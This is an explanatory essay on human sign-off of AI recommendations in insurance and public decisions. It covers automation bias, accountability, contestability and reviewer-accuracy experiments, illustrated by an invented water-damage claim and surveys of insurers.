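# Human sign-off on AI recommendations: accountability and the right to contest decisions in insurance and beyond

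## How a decision with human sign-off is made

Human sign-off means that a person approves a software recommendation before it takes effect as a decision. Insurers use it for claims and requests to pay for medical treatment, and public agencies use it for benefits and services. The software gathers the facts of a case and suggests an outcome, often with reasons and a draft letter. An employee, called the reviewer, then accepts the suggestion or departs from it, which is called an override. An outcome that refuses, reduces or ends a payment or service is called a denial.

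Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told US regulators in August 2026 that when he asks insurers about AI governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He said he mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little of it in writing. His remarks appear in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of committee papers from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate.

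The same committee has drafted a questionnaire for insurers, with adoption planned for its autumn 2026 meeting. The questionnaire sorts AI systems into three categories by how close they come to making a decision. "Automation" systems run without human intervention. "Augmentation" systems suggest an answer or give advice to a human who is making a decision. "Support" systems provide information without suggesting anything. Human sign-off falls under augmentation, but one claim can pass through all three kinds of system before it reaches a reviewer.

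### A water-damage claim

In this invented example, a homeowner named Ruth Dolan comes back from a weekend away to find an inch of water on her kitchen floor. Her policy covers damage from a sudden burst but not from gradual seepage, meaning water that has leaked slowly over weeks or months. She uploads fourteen photographs, an invoice from the plumber, another from the firm that dried the floor, and the plumber's two-page report. The plumber describes a pipe fitting under the sink that split clean through. Near the end, he also mentions old brown staining on the back of the cabinet, which he attributes to a tap that used to drip.

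The software first determines whether a person will look at the claim. Dolan's insurer pays small claims automatically when nothing in the file points to an exclusion. Her file contains the word "staining" and two photographs showing a brown patch, so the software sends her claim to a queue headed "coverage query" instead. The claims handler who reviews it therefore knows before he opens the file that something may be wrong with it. He never sees the claims that were paid automatically, so he cannot notice that some of them had the same brown patch.

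Next the software turns the documents into a form with a dozen fields. One field records visible staining and now contains "yes", and another records the age of the plumbing. No field records the condition of the broken part, so the form leaves out the split fitting. This omission is hard to catch because a reviewer can check every entry against the document it came from and find nothing false.

The software classifies the claim as "gradual seepage", with a score of 83%, because the form lists old plumbing and staining but no burst, and so resembles earlier files that ended as seepage. In this system the score measures how closely a claim resembles past files, so it is only as good as the decisions in them. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn of this problem in health insurance, where a tool that learns from an insurer's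 old denials treats even the mistaken ones as correct.

Then the handler opens the file. His screen shows a five-line summary, the score, and the four photographs that the software ranked as most relevant, two of them of the brown patch. He has to click a link to read the plumber's report. "Gradual seepage" is already in the category box, and the denial letter is ready below it. Mello and colleagues argue that when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, reviewers may start with a preconceived notion of the right answer. For complex medical requests, they want a professional to assess the file without seeing an AI-made summary and recommended denial.

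The handler can accept the recommendation with one click. To override it, he has to choose a new category, write a reason, get a supervisor's agreement and replace the letter, which takes about thirty minutes. He has seven hours for seventy files, or six minutes each, so an override uses up the time for four other customers. He reads the summary, looks at the brown patch, and approves.

Imsirovic offered the regulators a useful test for cases like this one, which is to ask whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. Dolan's handler has the authority, at least on paper, and the information is one click away. But he is short of time, and the screen's design gives him little reason to spend it on her plumber's report.

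Parts of Dolan's story match what home insurers have told regulators, but the preselected box and the thirty-minute override are invented. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) covers 194 companies that answered a survey by ten US states. Forty-four used AI models to triage claims, 36 used them to evaluate images of losses, and some mentioned tools that classify documents. Only two used models to set the settlement amount, and a couple were researching approval and denial. Some insurers were therefore already using AI for the early steps of a claim like Dolan's three years ago, but a machine-drafted denial would have been unusual. More recently, EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, lists extracting data from invoices and medical reports among insurers' current uses of generative AI.

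The claim fits awkwardly with the US regulators' draft definitions, under which a model has "direct consumer impact" if it augments or automates a decision. A model that only extracts facts would be "support". On a literal reading, an insurer could leave it out of the count of models with direct consumer impact, though it would still have to list the system. Yet Dolan lost her best piece of evidence at the extraction step. Over 60% of the image-evaluation models in Gaffney's survey were support models of this kind. The life insurers' trade body asked the regulators to exclude algorithms that make no autonomous decisions, which would have created a much larger gap. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), the regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions.

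### The letter and the appeal

Dolan receives a letter that cites long-term seepage and quotes the exclusion. She can ask the insurer to reconsider, which is called an internal appeal. If that fails, she may be able to take the dispute to an independent body, which is called external review. Her options depend on where she lives and what kind of insurance she has.

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Dolan has a right of appeal, but she does not know that the form left out the split fitting. She may well write back to say that the damage was sudden, attach the same report, and reach a second handler who opens the same summary. For her appeal to be effective, she needs to know which facts the insurer relied on, and someone has to read the original documents again.

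Gaffney found that in 2023 fewer than 10% of home insurers told customers more than the law requires about which data they used and why. Many insurers skipped the question of whether customers could challenge or correct their data beyond the rights in federal credit-reporting law. Of those that answered, a little under half said customers could do so for claims.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If Dolan's complaint reaches a regulator, the insurer has to answer for the denial, and it will probably turn to the handler who approved it. He can explain his approval, but he did not choose the fields on the form, the threshold that sent her claim to his queue, or the target of seventy files a day. A software vendor and two or three managers made those choices, and none of them has heard of Dolan.

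The handler's mistake is also an example of automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, which experimenters have studied in many kinds of work. The bias takes two forms, following a wrong recommendation and missing a fact that the software did not flag, and the handler did both. Blaming his psychology alone would be hard to justify, because with six minutes a file, a handler without this tendency might also have approved the letter.

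### When only possible denials reach a person

Dolan's insurer pays clear claims automatically and sends doubtful ones to a handler. The Bank of England, in its surveys of financial firms, calls this design "semi-autonomous", meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone and people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. The arrangement has become controversial in US health insurance, above all in prior authorization, where a patient needs the insurer's approval before a plan covers a treatment.

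There is a decent case for automatically approving requests that are clearly allowable. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of the government's own Medicare coverage, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Making those patients wait for a doctor to look briefly at each request does them little good. Mello and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of how insurers use AI, support automatic approval in clear cases because it shortens delays and leaves reviewers more time for hard ones.

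Far more insurers report using AI for approvals than for denials. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises answers from 93 health insurers to a survey by 16 states. Of the 76 that sold individual plans, 52 reported AI use for approving prior authorizations and nine for denying them. These counts appear to include planned and trial uses as well as working systems.

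Wayne DeVeydt, chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have maintained that they never use AI to deny it. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* includes a response from Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners. She accepts that these statements are technically true, since no AI clicks the deny button, but objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway" and what condition those cases are in when a clinician gets them.

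Sutter's firm handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she has a stake in this dispute. But her point follows logically wherever only people can deny requests and people see only the flagged ones. If software clears 900 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 100 to doctors, who refuse 40, the doctors have made all 40 refusals, but only among requests the software flagged. The 900 it cleared could not be refused, even if a doctor would have refused some of them. The 60 patients whose requests the doctors approved had to wait longer for the same answer.

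To find out whether the software flags the wrong cases, outsiders would need to compare approval, denial and overturn rates for routed and unrouted requests. Sutter asks insurers to publish these rates, but TechTarget reports that most do not provide that level of detail. Without them, outsiders can read "AI never denies care" only as a claim that a human takes the last step. Even that claim may not hold for the whole industry, given the nine companies in Humphreys's survey, though some of them may only have been exploring the idea.

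### Approving cases and monitoring a system

Reviewing individual cases and monitoring the system catch different errors. A reviewer who approves a case asks whether that decision is right, while someone who monitors the system asks how often it goes wrong, for whom, and at which step.

Dolan's handler, for example, sees his files one at a time, so to spot the missing field on her form he would have to notice a pattern in what is absent from them. A colleague who checks 200 random water claims a month, both paid and refused, against the original documents would probably find the problem within a few weeks. That would help later customers, but it would help Dolan only if the insurer reopened her claim.

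Counting overrides takes less work than rereading files, but an insurer learns much less from it. If handlers override 1% of recommendations, the software may be right 99% of the time, or the handlers may be approving recommendations without checking them. Imsirovic told the regulators that an insurer should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a sensible minimum, though one example shows only that an override is possible. He was stricter about monitoring, and called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to a change.

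Some firms want the balance to shift towards monitoring. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants said that agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) challenges the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more testing and monitoring, and limits on the outcomes of entire systems. Firms have an interest in this because case-by-case review takes staff time, but their position is also reasonable, since nobody can usefully approve each of several hundred small steps. However, monitoring helps a person with a refused claim only if it leads the firm to go back to individual files.

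### How many insurers use such tools

The best adoption figures come from regulators' surveys, but they are hard to compare. The US home insurance survey covered only "more advanced" models, while the health insurance survey, which NAIC ran from November 2024 to January 2025, also counted simpler statistical ones. EIOPA asked about generative AI. The latest insurance-only figure for Britain seems to be in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and it is based on 19 respondents. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a newer survey in October 2026, but its headline figure, reported in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), covers financial firms of every kind.

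| Who answered | Number | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| US home insurers, 2023 (Gaffney) | 194 | 70% use AI, plan to, or plan to explore it; 54% report it in claims |
| US health insurers, 2024–25 (Humphreys; Mello and colleagues) | 93 | 92% use AI, plan to, or plan to explore it; 84% use it now; 44% for deciding claims, 37% for prior authorization |
| Insurers in 25 European countries, 2026 (EIOPA) | 347 | Nearly two-thirds use generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage |
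| UK insurers, 2024 (Bank of England) | 19 | 95% use AI |
| UK financial firms, 2026 (Lewis Silkin) | 196 | 86% use AI |

The British figure of 86% is up from 75% in 2024, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since then, and that most of the detailed findings draw on 105 full responses. In that smaller group, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Lewis Silkin puts the share with broadly autonomous agents at 2%. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes. Mitton and Smith's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026) reports that keeping a human in the loop also remains a core principle for European insurers using generative AI, and that about a further 23% plan to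 adopt the technology within three years.

A large majority of insurers in these surveys use AI somewhere, and most of those that describe its role say that it advises people. The percentages count companies, so an insurer testing one document reader in one office counts the same as an insurer that runs every claim through it. Nobody can work out from these figures how many letters like Dolan's insurers send each year.

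## What theory says a signature can and cannot do

An insurer can easily measure how often its reviewers agree with the software, but a rate slightly below 100% is weak evidence that anyone is checking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the software recommends 10,000 denials and 1,000 of them are wrong. Reviewer A reads the files with some care and reverses 30% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones. Reviewer B reverses 5% of all recommendations at random, without opening a file.

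| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials reversed | 300 | 50 | 0 |
| Correct denials reversed | 180 | 450 | 0 |
| Agreement with the software | 95.2% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong denials left | 700 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes of both kinds | 880 | 1,400 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers have almost the same agreement rate, but B leaves 250 more people with a wrong denial. If mistaken payments also count, B's decisions are worse than the software's would have been without a reviewer.

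In the general formula, N is the number of recommended denials and e is the share of them that are wrong. The reviewer reverses a share c of the wrong denials and a share f of the correct ones.

Agreement rate = 1 − [e × c + (1 − e) × f]

Wrong denials left = N × e × (1 − c)

The agreement rate depends on e, c and f together, so many combinations produce the same rate. If reviewers agree with 95% of 10,000 recommendations, they override 500. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were wrong denials, between 500 and 1,000 wrong denials remain, depending on how many overrides corrected a mistake. The agreement rate alone therefore cannot show whether review works.

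Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong one as a right one. A is fifteen times as likely, while B is equally likely to reverse either. This test treats a wrongly refused claim and a wrongly paid one as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Someone who cares only about wrongful denials should prefer even B to no reviewer, because B reverses 50 wrongful denials by chance.

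The agreement rate is more useful when the insurer also knows how often the software is wrong. If 10% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers agree with 99.9% of the 10,000, they have accepted at least 990 of the 1,000 wrong ones. An insurer can estimate the software's error rate by having experienced handlers decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendations.

Medical testing has a similar problem. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that looks for plasma cells in bone marrow, where they may be only 1% to 15% of the cells. A model can achieve high overall accuracy by classifying the common cells correctly while missing many of the rare plasma cells that decide the diagnosis.

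*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British regulatory guidance warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as solely automated. By that measure, B looks slightly more independent than A. A manager who responded by setting a target for overrides could easily turn an A into a B.

### The work that automation leaves to people

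Reviewer B is a caricature, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, argues that automation pushes people toward behaving this way. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator whatever was too hard to automate. The operator then has to watch the system for faults and take over when one occurs.

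People do both of these jobs badly. According to Bainbridge, experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the time relied on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

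Bainbridge also argues that if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for checking those decisions. He can only ask whether they look acceptable, which she calls "an impossible task".

Only some of this applies to insurance. The half-hour limit does not apply directly, because a claims file does not change while the handler reads it and he has to act on every one. But clicking "approve" seventy times a day closely resembles keeping a log. The concern about skills also applies, since a handler hired after the software arrived may never have classified a water claim from the documents alone. He also gets little feedback, because a customer who gives up never tells him he was wrong. Gitau similarly argues that pathologists who hand routine slides to software may gradually lose the ability to see when it is wrong, but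 he provides no measurements.

The "impossible task" objection is weaker in Ruth Dolan's case. It applies best to a judgment that no reviewer could reconstruct, such as a forecast of how many days a patient will need to recover. Dolan's handler had an easier job, because anyone who read the plumber's two pages would have had more information than the software had.

One argument for human review is that people can notice when a case is odd and treat it differently. Software learns mostly from common cases and does worse on rare ones, as three law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), point out in *Humans in the Loop*. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge belongs to, argues that engineers wrongly regard human variability as a liability to remove or control. It calls this variability an indispensable asset and says few of the field's own solutions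 would work without it. Green, who criticizes most human-oversight rules, also accepts that officials need discretion, because no rule can anticipate everyone's circumstances.

This is a good argument for involving people, but it supports requiring a signature only if the unusual case still looks unusual when it reaches the reviewer. Dolan's claim looked like ordinary seepage by then, so discretion could have helped her only if the handler had gone back to the original report.

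Such checking adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. She also argues that if people are to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, it has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient. An insurer that designed its system this way might lose much of the time it hoped to save.

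### Who takes the blame

When review fails, the person who approved the result is the easiest one to find. That person often takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

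Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

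She finds the same mismatch between control and responsibility in aviation. Software controls most of a modern flight, but US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. They raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that plane.

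Green describes a case closer to the work of a claims office. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, and the city's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Two officers were punished, though by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to adopt such an inaccurate system.

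It is less clear that claims handlers will become crumple zones in public. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and she suggests this was partly because the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Blame can also shift away from operators after an accident. Crootof and colleagues recall that Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, before investigators found a flaw in the flight-control system and gaps in the training materials. Wrong denials also tend to come to light slowly, through files and statistics, so the public may blame the insurer more than the handler. Inside the company, the handler could still be blamed, because a supervisor who looks into Dolan's complaint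 will find only the handler's name on the file.

There is still good reason to want a named person to sign. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. Dolan is better off if she can ask someone why the insurer refused her claim than if everyone she calls blames the system. But the handler can give her a useful answer only if he had his own reason for the decision, or at least read and understood the one the software supplied.

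In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) discusses AI agents that produce software. He observes that someone who understands nothing about the work can satisfy a rule that requires only approval. A one-word approval can still follow real thought if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. He therefore proposes that every important choice carry a note of what would have changed it, in a form that a third party can test.

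Dolan's file might then contain the sentence "Refused as gradual seepage; would have been paid if a part had failed suddenly." Anyone who compared that sentence with the plumber's report would see the mistake. The software could draft the sentence, and the handler could approve it without reading it. Lumbroso accepts that people or systems can invent such conditions, but points out that an outsider can at least test them. His support for the idea is thin because it comes mainly from his own projects, which he presents only as illustrations. For insurance denials the idea still looks promising, because the policy wording already states many of the conditions.

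### Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments have made human review a standard safeguard. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He has two objections to such policies.

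Green first argues that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Reviewers follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and the usual remedies do not reliably help. Explanations can increase trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors, and much of the research Green relies on concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which no document in the defendant's file can answer. His conclusion may be too pessimistic for claims that depend on a checkable fact, such as Dolan's, where a document in the file contained the answer.

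The other objection is that a human-review rule makes a flawed system look acceptable. Green's main example is State v. Loomis, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could use a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy, which a judge's discretion does not improve, and about its effect on due process. It approved the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, so it needs to be good enough for that use.

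He adds that oversight policies let agencies claim credit for the algorithm's precision and then point to the human when someone complains. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's objectivity but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics raised concerns. This objection would still apply if reviewers became very good at their work. Even if a reviewer corrected every wrong match in a facial recognition system, people who object to police surveillance would still object to the system.

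Green does not want to remove the reviewer and let the software decide alone. He would leave most of the work to an algorithm only where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Where the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, he would have people decide without it. In mixed cases he would keep people in charge by default and add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

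His main proposal is to make institutions prove that oversight works before they start using a system, and to assume that it does not work until they do. An agency would have to justify in writing why it wants the algorithm. It would then test how people and the software perform together, first in laboratory experiments with ordinary people and later with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the results, and the agency would keep monitoring its staff's overrides once the system was in use.

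An insurer could run a test like this fairly easily. It could take several hundred old water claims whose correct outcomes it has established from the original documents, including some that the software got wrong. Its handlers would then review them on the usual screen at six minutes a file. The insurer could use the results to estimate c and f and learn, before any customer received a letter, whether its handlers resemble reviewer A or reviewer B. Handlers who know they are in a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the results might overstate how well they normally perform, which is one reason to keep checking samples after launch.

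The public-approval step is harder to transfer to private insurers, which have no city council to report to. An insurance regulator could give approval instead, but it would need staff who can judge experiments. Delay would also mean more mistakes if the software makes fewer than the people it would assist. Still, it seems right to put the burden of proof on the firm, because a firm that tells regulators its reviewers catch errors is making a factual claim and has the files needed to test it.

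### The jobs a human might do

Whether review works depends on what the reviewer is there to do. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. They warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers add a person to fix a weakness in an algorithm without asking how the two will work together. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", a kind of list that Bainbridge criticised in 1983.

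Their article names nine roles a human may fill. The last column of the table applies them to a reviewer who approves a recommendation without examining the case.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Can a bare signature do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adapt the result to the situation | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate | Only in appearance |
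| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Hardly |
| Accountability | Be someone who can bear liability or blame | Partly, by supplying a name |
| Stand-in | Show that a human was involved | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, a little |
| "Warm body" | Keep a person in a job | Yes |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No |

The roles a signature performs well help Dolan very little. She needs someone to correct the mistake or, failing that, to explain the decision in a way that lets her challenge it. A signature may even help the insurer resist her challenge. According to Crootof and colleagues, one reason the law encourages firms and agencies to keep a human in the loop is that doing so shields decisions from challenge.

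Some of the roles also conflict. A reviewer whose job is to slow the process down will not keep that role for long in an office that measures files per hour. If managers question handlers about overrides but never about approvals, approving is safer for the handlers, which gives them a reason to stop correcting errors.

The dignitary role is the hardest to judge because its value does not depend on accuracy. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what is at stake for them, such as falling into need if they lose benefits. It cites Morgan v. United States for the principle that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it.

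The argument concerns public power, so it applies less directly to a dispute over an insurance contract. But a refused operation or a ruined kitchen can matter as much to someone as many decisions by a public office. If the argument extends to insurers, it counts against sign-off alone. Dolan's handler decided without hearing from her. If she calls, she may reach a sympathetic employee who has no power to change the result. A short conversation with a handler who could reopen the claim would show her more respect than a signature from someone she will never speak to.

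### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Green notes that it has wide support there but no agreed meaning. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system, people as well as software, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One way to test this is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the outcome changes. Dolan's policy covers sudden bursts, so it should matter whether the fitting split. The form has no field for the broken part, so the software would have recommended denial either way. Her handler could have made the whole process responsive to that fact by reading the report,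 but he read only the summary, so the tracking condition failed.

An insurer could fix this failure by adding a field to the form, without changing how people review claims. A human at the end of the process is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking, though a careful reviewer helps with facts that nobody thought to put on the form.

Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. If an insurer's managers mainly want to pay fewer claims, software that refuses Dolan's claim tracks their reasons well. The insurance policy partly addresses this problem because it sets out what both sides agreed to, and a regulator or court can compare the decision with it.

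Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Dolan's handler knows that he is answerable for the letter, but he does not know that the form leaves out the condition of broken parts. The manager who chose the form's fields could know that, but has never thought of themselves as answerable for Dolan's denial.

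Putting the handler's name on the letter does not solve this, and it may produce the crumple zone Elish describes. The insurer would come closer to satisfying tracing if it made a senior claims manager answerable for the form, the routing threshold and the daily target, and regularly gave that manager samples of files to check. The handler would still be answerable for reading what was in front of him, provided he had time to.

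## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Experimenters can measure whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes by giving them cases with known answers. An insurer can't learn this from how often its reviewers agree with the software. In the cleanest design, people judge the same cases without software, with correct advice and with wrong advice. Judging without software shows how often people make mistakes on their own. If reviewers get 20% of cases wrong alone and 50% wrong after bad advice, the advice explains only 30 of those 50 percentage points.

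Automation bias takes two forms, commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the software did not flag). Careful scoring separates these from ordinary mistakes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, researchers recorded automation bias only when a resident's answer matched the software's wrong suggestion.

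Psychologists have several explanations for why people follow software too readily. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) take four of them from research on how people check the codes someone else has assigned to survey answers. People save mental effort, use rules of thumb, trust sources they like, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. Reviewers can also fail at different points. One never opens the plumber's report, another reads it and decides the software must know better, and a third looks at the words "split clean through" without taking them in. A remedy that helps one of these reviewers may not help another.

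People can also trust algorithms too little. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes "algorithm aversion", where people prefer human judgment even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. So getting reviewers to reject more advice helps only if the advice they reject is mostly bad.

### Simulated flights and hospital scans

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, ran an early test with a simulated flight. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The others had only the instruments, and they did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers in two equal groups, and those with the computer had far lower response rates than those without it.

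*Automation*, a related report, compared the same events with and without an aid. It traced the omission errors to the presence of the aid and ruled out general complacency as the cause, but it also found that people with the aid did modestly better on events where the aid made no error. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

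*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Unlike students in a simulator, the radiologists were trained for the job. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

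A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how readers in both studies performed when the AI was wrong.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Aneurysm-free scans rated clear, no AI | The same scans rated clear, false AI finding |
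|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammography study, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong after bad advice. But the study compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from the good advice helping. The aneurysm study has the better comparison, because the same people also read the same scans without AI. False findings strongly swayed the beginners, but the most experienced readers judged as many scans clear as they had without AI. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, though, so the study cannot show that experienced readers are unaffected by false findings.

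*Augmentation or erosion* also warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also high, and a radiologist who saw that many mistakes in a real hospital might stop trusting the product within a week.

### Checking court filings in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested work much more like Ruth Dolan's water claim. A court can issue a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so in most cases nobody argues the debtor's side, and the debtor's main protection is the court's own check of the paperwork.

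The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend about four minutes on each, less than Dolan's handler had, and in that time they have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to block judgment. Automation bias cannot explain these mistakes, because the staff had no AI recommendation.

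The researchers built a "Default Assistant" with court staff and judges. It uses GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to assess each requirement in steps. It converts the case documents to text, retrieves the pages that seem relevant, extracts quotations and tables from them, and checks that each one appears in the original file. It then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the highlighted passages, and the reviewer makes the decision.

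To test it, the team recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training that one of the court's attorneys helped design. The team randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases averaging about 55 pages, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups used the same checklist and could open the full files. For each case, three trained law student assistants independently checked the answers, and the majority view counted as correct.

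Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 25.9% faster. The gains varied a lot by requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the suit came in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
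| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Only the first three accuracy gains were statistically significant. In those three tasks, a reviewer has to search many pages for one fact, and checking a suggested answer is faster than finding one. The same was true of Dolan's claim, where a handler might need several minutes to find one sentence in a stack of invoices and reports, but only seconds to confirm it once the software had highlighted it.

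Human review looks less useful when the results are compared with those of the assistant alone. If the seven rows count equally, the students averaged about 88% alone and 94% with the assistant, while the assistant alone averaged about 93%. The students added about one percentage point to the assistant's average, and the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant. Most of the students' improvement over working alone came from the assistant's help.

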